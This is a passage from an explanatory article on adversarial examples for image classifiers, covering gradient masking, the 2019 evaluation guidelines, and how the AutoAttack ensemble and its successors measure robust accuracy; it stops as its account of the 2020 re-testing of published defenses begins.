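# AutoAttack and RobustBench: how European researchers set the test for robust image classifiers, and whether language-model safety adopted it

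## Adversarial examples and why early defenses were misjudged, 2013–2019

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that measures how often small changes to a picture make an image classifier mislabel it. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen published it in 2020. They and colleagues at Princeton and at EPFL in Lausanne then built RobustBench, a public leaderboard and model collection that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Both projects were a response to unreliable measurements of earlier defenses. From 2013 onward, researchers reported high scores for many proposed defenses against such changes, but other researchers broke most of them soon after publication.

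An image classifier is usually a neural network, a function that takes the color values of a picture and returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could change a network's answer almost at will by adding a specially computed pattern too faint for a person to see. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. The same pictures often fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training images. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so the networks' depth could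 not be the whole cause.

### Definition and limits

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the definition compactly. Let g be a classifier that returns K scores, and let x be an image that g correctly labels c. Choose a distance d and a limit ε. An image z is an adversarial example for g at x if

argmaxₖ gₖ(z) ≠ c, d(x, z) ≤ ε, and every color value of z stays in the valid range.

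Most of the research uses two datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes. Each pixel has three color values from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, which lets an attacker raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 color values by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255. An ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to move one color value by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over two steps each.

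Researchers choose these limits so that the correct label cannot change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that an ℓ∞ change of 0.2, about six times the usual limit, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

The limit on pixel changes is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule they take from cryptography, where designers do not count on keeping an algorithm secret. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. Carlini and colleagues also argue for writing the threat model down because without one no experiment could refute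 the claim that a defense works. They concede that the limit on pixel changes describes real attackers poorly, but argue for keeping it because a model that fails under this narrow rule will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

### PGD and adversarial training

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each color value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, moves every color value by the full limit in that direction, once:

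x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's standard attack, with the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack starts from a random point within the limit. At each step it recomputes the gradient and moves every color value by α. The projection Π then brings any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. When training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2, with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The steps could move a color value by 14 in total, but the projection would keep it within 8 of the original.

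They built their defense from the same attack. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes and E the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging change to a given image. The outer minimum is the defender's, to find parameters under which even that change does little harm. In practice the training program runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the network on the altered images instead of the originals. This had a price. A wide network that reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training fell to a clean accuracy of 87.3% after adversarial training.

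As the attacks grew stronger, the same adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 56.1% against FGSM to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every allowed change, and none of those three figures measures it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Nobody does it for networks of useful size, so researchers attack the networks instead. A successful attack on an image proves that the network is not robust there, but a failed one may mean either that the image is safe or that the search was poor. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high.

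A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a particular image alters the model's answer. The share of test images that are both correctly labeled and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Suppose that a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, that an attack fools it on 400 of those, and that certificates cover 200. Its robust accuracy then lies between 20% and 50%. In practice the lower bound was often far below the true figure, especially for models that had not been trained for certification. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available, but noted that the best uncertified defenses had much higher estimated robustness and that a proof covers only the images tested. Researchers continued to compare defenses by the upper bounds that attacks gave.

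Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final loss values clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. But the evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and many later defenses changed the network in ways that made its gradients useless.

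### Gradient masking

Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, shows how this happens. It replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code stays the same if the value rises to 0.69, and gains a seventh 1 when the value passes 0.7. Because the code is constant between steps, its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the damaging changes harder to find but doesn't remove them, so the model is no more robust.

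The designers of thermometer encoding knew that ordinary PGD could not get useful gradients through the staircase, so they built their own attack. Combined with adversarial training, the defense kept 80% accuracy against that attack at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noticed that in the published results, adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker without access to the defended model had done better than one with full access, which should not happen if the full-access attack works. They kept the staircase when computing the network's answer but substituted a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, a method they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% in their tests, so adding thermometer encoding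 had made the model less robust.

This was one of nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined. The nine were all the defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They tested each defense under the threat model its own authors had chosen.

| Defense | Dataset and limit | How it masked gradients | Accuracy under the new attack |
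|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Staircase function | 0% (30% with adversarial training) |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Missing or wrong gradients | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 (normalized) | Non-differentiable, partly random processing | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Randomness inside the network | 0% |
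| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Randomness at the input | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Very deep computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST (handwritten digits), ℓ2 0.005 (normalized) | Very deep computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | None found | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The other two were both forms of adversarial training, and the team could not reduce their accuracy below what had been claimed.

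The original evaluations had made ordinary mistakes. The stochastic activation pruning paper, whose defense switches off neurons at random, had tested it with a single gradient step computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues broke the defense by averaging the gradient over ten draws and fixing a numerical fault. The random resizing and padding paper had reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind, optimizing over the whole range of random transformations, and reduced accuracy to zero. The detector in the local intrinsic dimensionality paper, also listed in the table, was not meant as a defense.

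### The 2019 guidelines

Athalye and colleagues' paper won a best-paper award at the ICML conference in 2018. Carlini gave advice on testing defenses in a second talk there, and wrote it up in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). By February 2019, Carlini and colleagues, a group of nine researchers at Google Brain, MIT and Tübingen, had expanded the advice into guidelines.

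Above all, they call for adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense with knowledge of how it works. Anyone who proposes a defense should ask which attacks could defeat it and then show that every plausible one fails. Running the best existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because the people who chose those settings had tried them only on older defenses.

The guidelines also list checks that expose a broken attack. A multi-step attack should succeed more often than a single-step one, and a white-box attack more often than a black-box one. A larger perturbation limit should bring more successes, up to 100% when there is no limit. If doubling the number of steps changes the result, the attack had not finished. When one of these checks fails, the most likely explanation is a faulty attack, and the robust accuracy it produced is probably too high.

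The guidelines also recommend calculating accuracy using the most damaging attack for each image. Suppose a model labels all of a hundred images correctly when nobody attacks, but one attack fools it on images 1 to 30 and a second fools it on images 31 to 60. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, and so does their average, but an attacker who can use either one leaves 40%.

Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to treat the list as a test to pass, calling its items "neither necessary nor sufficient." Useless defenses that satisfy every item probably exist, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, among the strongest defenses known, does not satisfy them all. The guidelines could improve an evaluation, but two careful teams following them would still run different attacks, so their results could not be compared directly.

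### RobustML and DEEPSEC

Robust ML was one of two projects that had tried to make results comparable. Its organizers described the website as a community-run reference for the best defenses. It listed the claim made for each defense, the threat model, and any outside evaluations of the claim. Carlini and colleagues recommended the site, arguing that once someone has cut a claim of 99% to 80%, everyone should report 80%. But the site ran no attacks of its own and depended on volunteers to break other people's defenses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. In 2020, Croce and colleagues judged that outside evaluations were too rare for the site to show the state of the art.

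DEEPSEC, which Xiang Ling and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, was a software platform that ran many attacks against many defenses in a uniform way, without volunteers. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that its results should be disregarded except as evidence on how adversarial examples transfer between models. DEEPSEC scored each defense by its average accuracy over all attacks, although a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. The average also mixed threat models, with ℓ∞ attacks counting for about half and ℓ2 attacks for most of the rest. By this measure, one form of adversarial training scored higher than the others on CIFAR-10, although earlier attacks had shown it to be less robust than Mądry and colleagues' version.

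Averaging was only one of DEEPSEC's problems. DEEPSEC generated its adversarial examples on an undefended model and reused them against the defended ones, so no attack was run directly against the defense it was supposed to test. Some of the attack code was also faulty. FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time in DEEPSEC's report, but 66% of the time when Carlini reimplemented it and ran it on the same model. On CIFAR-10, the limits on how much an attack could change an image were three and six times the usual size. Carlini had co-written the rival guidelines, but several of these points don't depend on his judgment. For instance, DEEPSEC's own tables showed an attacker doing worse with a limit of 0.6 than with 0.2. This is impossible for a working attack, because every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one.

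### The position in early 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues estimated that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. Yet they broke all thirteen recent defenses they selected. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini was most troubled that defenses were still failing in the same ways. Researchers now argued at length, but wrongly, that their results did not come from masked gradients.

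He offered three explanations. Evaluating a defense well is hard, especially for people without a background in security. Each large conference received fifty to a hundred defense papers, more than the qualified reviewers could handle. And a researcher who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences seldom accept negative results.

Croce and Hein drew a more practical conclusion from the same record, which was that the field lacked a procedure that worked reliably without being tuned by hand for every new defense. They credited the guidelines as seminal work, but found that even researchers who tried to follow them could badly overestimate their defenses' robustness. PGD, on which most papers still relied, did not meet the need because its user had to choose a step size and it could fail outright with its usual loss function. AutoAttack's versions of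 PGD would fix both faults.

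## How AutoAttack works, 2019–2020

AutoAttack runs four attacks on a classifier, one after another, and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. Two of the attacks use a new algorithm, Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, and each tries to raise a different loss. Of the two older attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's output, and Square Attack makes random changes without using gradients.

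### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size chosen by the user. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, except with extremely small steps, which did no better in the end. Running PGD for longer therefore often gained nothing. Auto-PGD starts with very large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

Each iteration has two parts. The algorithm first takes a PGD step to a provisional point z:

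zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · s(∇f(xₖ)) )

Here f is the loss, η the step size and Π the same projection as in PGD. For ℓ∞ attacks s takes the sign of the gradient, and for ℓ2 attacks it rescales the gradient to length one. The algorithm then mixes in part of its previous move:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The last term, called momentum, steadies the search while the steps are still large.

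The first step size is 2ε. A color value may lie anywhere from ε below its original to ε above, so a provisional step of this size can move it from one end of its allowed range to the other. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255.

At certain iterations, called checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve η. Croce and Hein set the checkpoints as fractions of the total number of iterations:

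p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

Each interval between checkpoints is shorter than the one before it by 3% of the total iterations, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, so the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the search explore the allowed set before it settles on one region.

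The algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The first checkpoint comes after 22 steps, so the algorithm halves the step size there if 16 or fewer of them raised the loss (0.75 × 22 = 16.5). It also halves the step size if it left it unchanged at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. This second rule catches searches that cycle. For example, a search that repeatedly raises the loss for four steps and loses the gain on the fifth would pass the first test, because 80% of its steps raise the loss.

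After each halving of the step size, the search returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. If a run halves the step size at every checkpoint up to iteration 93, its steps shrink from 16 color levels to an eighth of a level. The checkpoints scale with the budget, so a run of 1,000 iterations explores for 220 iterations before its first check. Its loss rises more slowly than in a short run but ends higher.

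Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes each, on 43 networks built to resist ℓ∞ changes, giving every attack the same budget. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. On average, it left 54.0% accuracy, only slightly less than the 54.8% left by the PGD version that most often did best. But the best step size for PGD varied from network to network, and users of Auto-PGD didn't have to find it. PGD's clear wins came mostly from versions that kept the extreme step of 2ε throughout, on networks that probably masked their gradients. Croce and Hein suggest that steps of that size amount to an informed random search.

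### Why cross-entropy fails when scores are large

PGD's other fault lies in its loss. A classifier's raw scores, called logits, can be any numbers. To compute cross-entropy, a program first turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and then takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient of the last term with respect to the image is the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Collecting terms gives

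∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ

When the network is nearly certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every weight in the formula is close to 0.

If a network gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The gradients of the three logits then have weights of −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016, which give PGD a direction to follow. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's answer to any image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the second probability falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, and the single-precision numbers that most networks use cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0. All three weights become zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction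 to follow.

In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) tested a published CIFAR-10 defense. PGD with cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 90.2%. After they divided the network's logits by a million, which doesn't change its predictions, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%. A larger step size reduced it further, to 2.5%.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had proposed another loss in 2017, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Its gradient does not vanish as the network's confidence rises. But its value depends on the scale of the logits, and in the example it goes from −2 to −200. Croce and Hein warned that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too.

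### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein removed the scale by dividing one difference of logits by another. Let π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on be the classes in order of their logits, highest first. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

For logits (5, 3, 1) this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and for (500, 300, 100) it gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. Adding the same constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right, and becomes positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. If the runner-up in the first example rises from 3 to 4, the loss rises to −0.25. The denominator would be zero if the top scores tied, so the version in Torchattacks, a library of attack code, adds 10⁻¹² to it.

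Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy on the 43 networks to 48.5% with the DLR loss, 49.5% with Carlini and Wagner's and 54.0% with cross-entropy. On individual networks, however, Carlini and Wagner's loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. On average, the choice of loss mattered several times more than the choice between Auto-PGD and PGD. On networks trained against ℓ2 changes, the three losses gave nearly the same results.

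AutoAttack mostly uses a targeted form of the loss, which steers the image toward one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2 )

The denominator has to change because t may be the class in third place. With the old denominator, the loss for the third class in the example would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1 however the logits moved, so its gradient would be zero. The new formula needs at least four classes. If the example had a fourth class with a logit of −1, the new denominator would be 5 − (1 − 1)/2 = 5, and the loss would be −0.4 for the class in second place and −0.8 for the one in third.

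Targeted Auto-PGD runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Any wrong answer counts as a success, even if it isn't the target. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, the targeted attack left accuracy lower than the untargeted form did in 35 of 36 comparisons, sometimes by more than 10 points. The comparison somewhat favored the targeted attack, which had nine runs per image while the untargeted attack had five. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the untargeted attack usually did better.

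### FAB

PGD and Auto-PGD search within a fixed distance ε of the image for the point with the highest loss. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) instead looks for the nearest adversarial example at any distance, and AutoAttack counts the image as broken if that example is within ε. One run of FAB is enough to estimate robust accuracy at every value of ε, whereas PGD needs a new run for each.

If the boundary between two classes were flat, a formula would give the distance to it exactly. FAB treats the boundary as flat in the neighborhood of the current point. For the correct class c and another class l, the ℓ∞ distance is then

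| f_l − f_c | / ‖ ∇f_l − ∇f_c ‖₁

where f_l and f_c are the two logits and the denominator adds up the absolute values of the difference between their gradients. If the logits differ by 2 and the denominator is 400, moving every color value by 0.005, or 1.3 of the 255 steps, should reach the boundary. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. FAB's result therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, which Croce and Hein proved for the whole algorithm. On the network that had kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD, FAB left 0.3% with no rescaling.

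The algorithm goes as follows.

1. At the current point, compute the flat approximation of the boundary with each wrong class and pick the nearest.
2. Find the closest point on that flat boundary to the current point, and the closest point on it to the original image, keeping all color values valid.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, going slightly too far so as to cross the real boundary. The point nearest the original image gets a small weight (at most a tenth on CIFAR-10), which keeps the search from drifting away.
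4. If the network now gives a wrong answer, save the point if it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back toward the original image. Return to the first step.
5. After the last iteration, search along the line between the best adversarial example and the original image for a still closer one, using three more evaluations of the network.

An earlier attack, DeepFool, also approximated the classifier's decision boundaries as flat. It stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer and had no step that pulled the altered image back toward the original, so it was fast but tended to change the image more than necessary.

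Croce and Hein tested FAB and PGD on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five limits each, restarting both attacks 100 times. Under ℓ2 limits, FAB reduced average accuracy to 35.6% and PGD to 44.9%. Under ℓ∞ limits, the results were close, at 45.5% for FAB and 46.1% for PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD reduced accuracy slightly more than FAB under both types of limit.

The original FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit at each iteration, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's thousand classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen class, so it needs a single gradient. AutoAttack runs this version for the same nine classes as targeted Auto-PGD. FAB is a poor choice against networks with random components because it stops on or just past the boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer.

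### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), by four researchers at EPFL and Tübingen, describes a black-box attack that uses only the network's scores and needs no gradients. It uses random search, a method that dates from 1963. The program tries a random change to the image and keeps it if it helps.

In the ℓ∞ version, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it raises or lowers red, green and blue by the full ε, choosing the direction for each color at random. It then picks a square at a random position and shifts all the values inside it to the upper or lower edge of their allowed range, again choosing at random for each color. It submits the result to the network and keeps the square only if the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score has narrowed. The attack repeats this step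 with new squares until the network gives a wrong answer or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as Auto-PGD's steps do. In AutoAttack they cover 80% of the image at first, and their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, their sides shrink from 29 pixels to 4. The ℓ2 version follows a different rule because all pixels share one allowance for change. It picks two square windows, erases the change in one and uses the freed allowance in the other.

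Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because the first layer of most image networks slides a small square filter across the picture. They proved that, among shapes of a given area, a square contains the most filter positions. They then tested each design choice on an ordinary ImageNet network at a limit of 0.05. Changing scattered pixels in independent directions took an average of 401 queries per image, compared with 73 for squares with one direction per color. Replacing the opening stripes with random noise raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. SignHunter, the strongest earlier attack of this kind, took 129 on average. The paper's convergence proof is less useful because it covers a simpler variant on smooth networks with no limit on the change.

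Square Attack's advantage over gradient-based attacks is clearest on networks that mask their gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against ℓ∞ changes, using an ℓ2 limit of 2.0. PGD with 100 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

### Running the four together

The standard version begins with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, followed by targeted Auto-PGD, targeted FAB and Square Attack. Each attack receives only the images that the network still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. In one run logged on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and code, the network labeled 93.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly before any attack. AutoAttack divided those images into 37 batches and set aside the mislabeled ones. The first attack made the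 network mislabel 53 of the 256 images in the first batch.

AutoAttack takes much more computation when the network is robust. If the first attack succeeds on an image, that image needs at most about 200 passes through the network, half forward to compute scores and half backward to compute gradients. An image that withstands all four attacks needs about 9,700 passes: 200 for the first attack, 1,800 for targeted Auto-PGD, 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack.

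Croce and Hein picked attacks that fail in different circumstances. On at least one network in their tests, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but under 12 for targeted Auto-PGD. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, a per-image scoring method that Carlini and colleagues' guidelines had recommended.

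The software offers three preset versions. By default, each Auto-PGD or FAB run uses 100 iterations. Hugging Face hosts an adapted copy of the code.

| Attack | Standard | Plus | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run | 5 runs | 1 run, averaging 20 gradients per step |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | – | 5 runs | 1 run, averaging 20 gradients per step |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 target classes | 9 target classes | – |
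| FAB | – | 5 runs | – |
| FAB, targeted | 9 target classes | 9 target classes | – |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries | – |

The "plus" version adds untargeted attacks with restarts, which makes it slower and slightly stronger. The randomized version is for defenses that give different outputs for the same image. It averages 20 gradients at each point, a method Athalye and colleagues used against such defenses in 2018. Cross-entropy loss works best here, despite its other faults. Raising this loss lowers the network's confidence in the correct label, so the image stays misclassified across more of the random outputs. Croce and Hein's paper also tested a form of Square Attack that averaged 20 outputs, but the randomized preset omits it.

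The first release, in March 2020, used the untargeted DLR and FAB attacks with five restarts. The developers switched to targeted versions in August 2020, according to the project's notes, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. In 2021 they added an ℓ1 version, for limits on the sum of all the changes, and in September of that year they added automatic checks for cases where the standard version might be unreliable.

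### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call the ensemble parameter-free because the user doesn't have to tune it for each new classifier. They fixed the algorithms' constants in advance, including Auto-PGD's momentum weight of 0.75, its threshold of 0.75 and the numbers that place its checkpoints, FAB's step back of a tenth, and Square Attack's starting size and shrinking schedule. Auto-PGD on its own leaves only the number of iterations open, and AutoAttack fixes that at 100. The user still supplies the type of limit and its size.

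AutoAttack's constants and budgets are compromises. In Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues had started with squares covering 5% of the image for ordinary ImageNet networks, 30% for two broken defenses and 80% for hardened MNIST networks, but AutoAttack uses 80% for everything. The standard Square Attack left 20.4% accuracy on one network whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes. When Croce and Hein doubled the queries and ran the attack ten times, it left 8.0% on 500 images.

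Fixed settings prevent researchers from weakening the test, by accident or on purpose, and make results comparable across papers. Carlini and colleagues' objection to relying on default settings still applies. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### Cheaper and stronger successors

Much of AutoAttack's running time goes into attacks that seldom cause further misclassifications. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran the ensemble one stage at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On an adversarially trained wide network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy took 74 seconds, after which 28.6% of the images were misclassified. Targeted Auto-PGD took 556 seconds and raised the figure to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack ran for a further 1,893 seconds, more than three quarters of the total, and caused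 no more misclassifications. The results were almost the same on two other adversarially trained networks.

On the fourth network, which masked its gradients, FAB again added nothing, but Square Attack raised the share of misclassified images from 75.6% to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues concluded that FAB and Square Attack aren't worth the extra computation on networks with sound gradients. But someone testing a new defense usually doesn't know whether its gradients are sound. The evidence against FAB is more straightforward, though it comes from only four networks.

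Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, with a method called AutoAE. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the attack, and the number of iterations for it, that breaks the most additional images per iteration. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 40 in 50 iterations, B breaks images 1 to 50 in 100, and C breaks images 41 to 55 in 25. AutoAE adds A first, because it breaks the most images per iteration (0.8). It adds C next, because C breaks fifteen more images in 25 iterations, while B breaks only ten more in 100. B would then add nothing, even though it breaks the most images on its own.

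This greedy procedure is guaranteed to produce a list that breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible list of the same total length. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the list, so Liu and colleagues relied on experiments for other networks. They built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, from a pool of eleven attacks and with at most 1,000 iterations in total. They then ran the two ensembles unchanged on 45 leading defenses from RobustBench. In all but one case, the measured robust accuracy was at least as low as with existing ensembles, and in 29 cases it was below the lowest previously known value.

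On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ comparison, AutoAE's figures were only 0.01 to 0.09 points below AutoAttack's, or one to nine images out of 10,000. The more useful gain was in computation, since AutoAttack can use 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries on one image. AutoAE needs less computation partly because it has no gradient-free attack. All eleven of its candidate attacks follow gradients, so an ensemble built from them lacks Square Attack's safeguard against gradient masking.

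*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes a way to reduce the computation needed for a single evaluation. Successful attacks on a given defense tend to start out in similar directions, and the method uses this pattern to choose better starting points. It also tracks statistics on each image during the run and stops attacking those that look hardest to break. It lowered accuracy further than existing methods did on every one of nearly 50 defenses, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. An earlier entry based on the method had won a 2021 competition among 1,681 teams.

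Targeted Auto-PGD is strong but needs nine runs. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), two researchers at the University of Szeged, tried to get the same result from one run by changing the losses, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Their simplest variant computes the initial gradient with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR for the main search. The reverse order did worse than DLR alone. An improved variant adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class in tenth place, until the class in that position stops changing from step to step.

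On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, untargeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 70.28% with the cross-entropy loss and 68.23% with the DLR loss. The simple hybrid reduced it to 67.67%, the improved hybrid to 67.44%, and targeted Auto-PGD to 67.29%. The improved hybrid took 275 seconds and the targeted attack took 1,938. The hybrid was weaker than the targeted attack on all twelve networks tested, by less than 0.2 percentage points on eleven and by 0.7 on the other.

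Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest putting their variants into AutoAttack in place of untargeted DLR, which the standard version no longer uses. Replacing the standard version's cross-entropy attack instead would make little difference. When they combined each untargeted attack with the targeted one, using the improved hybrid instead of cross-entropy changed the final accuracy by at most 0.08 points and hardly reduced the run time. The hybrid is more useful by itself, as a quick estimate for researchers who lack the computing time for nine targeted runs.

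## The 2020 re-testing of published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 trained networks from 35 papers, most of them from recent machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. As far as they knew, this was the largest independent evaluation of defenses to date. Of the 49 networks without random components, 48 were less robust than their designers had reported.

### How the study worked

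Croce and Hein attacked the designers' own networks wherever they could. Of the 49 networks, 42 were public and the designers supplied four on request. Croce and Hein retrained the other three using the designers' code. Several groups did not reply or could not supply a network, so their defenses are missing from the study.

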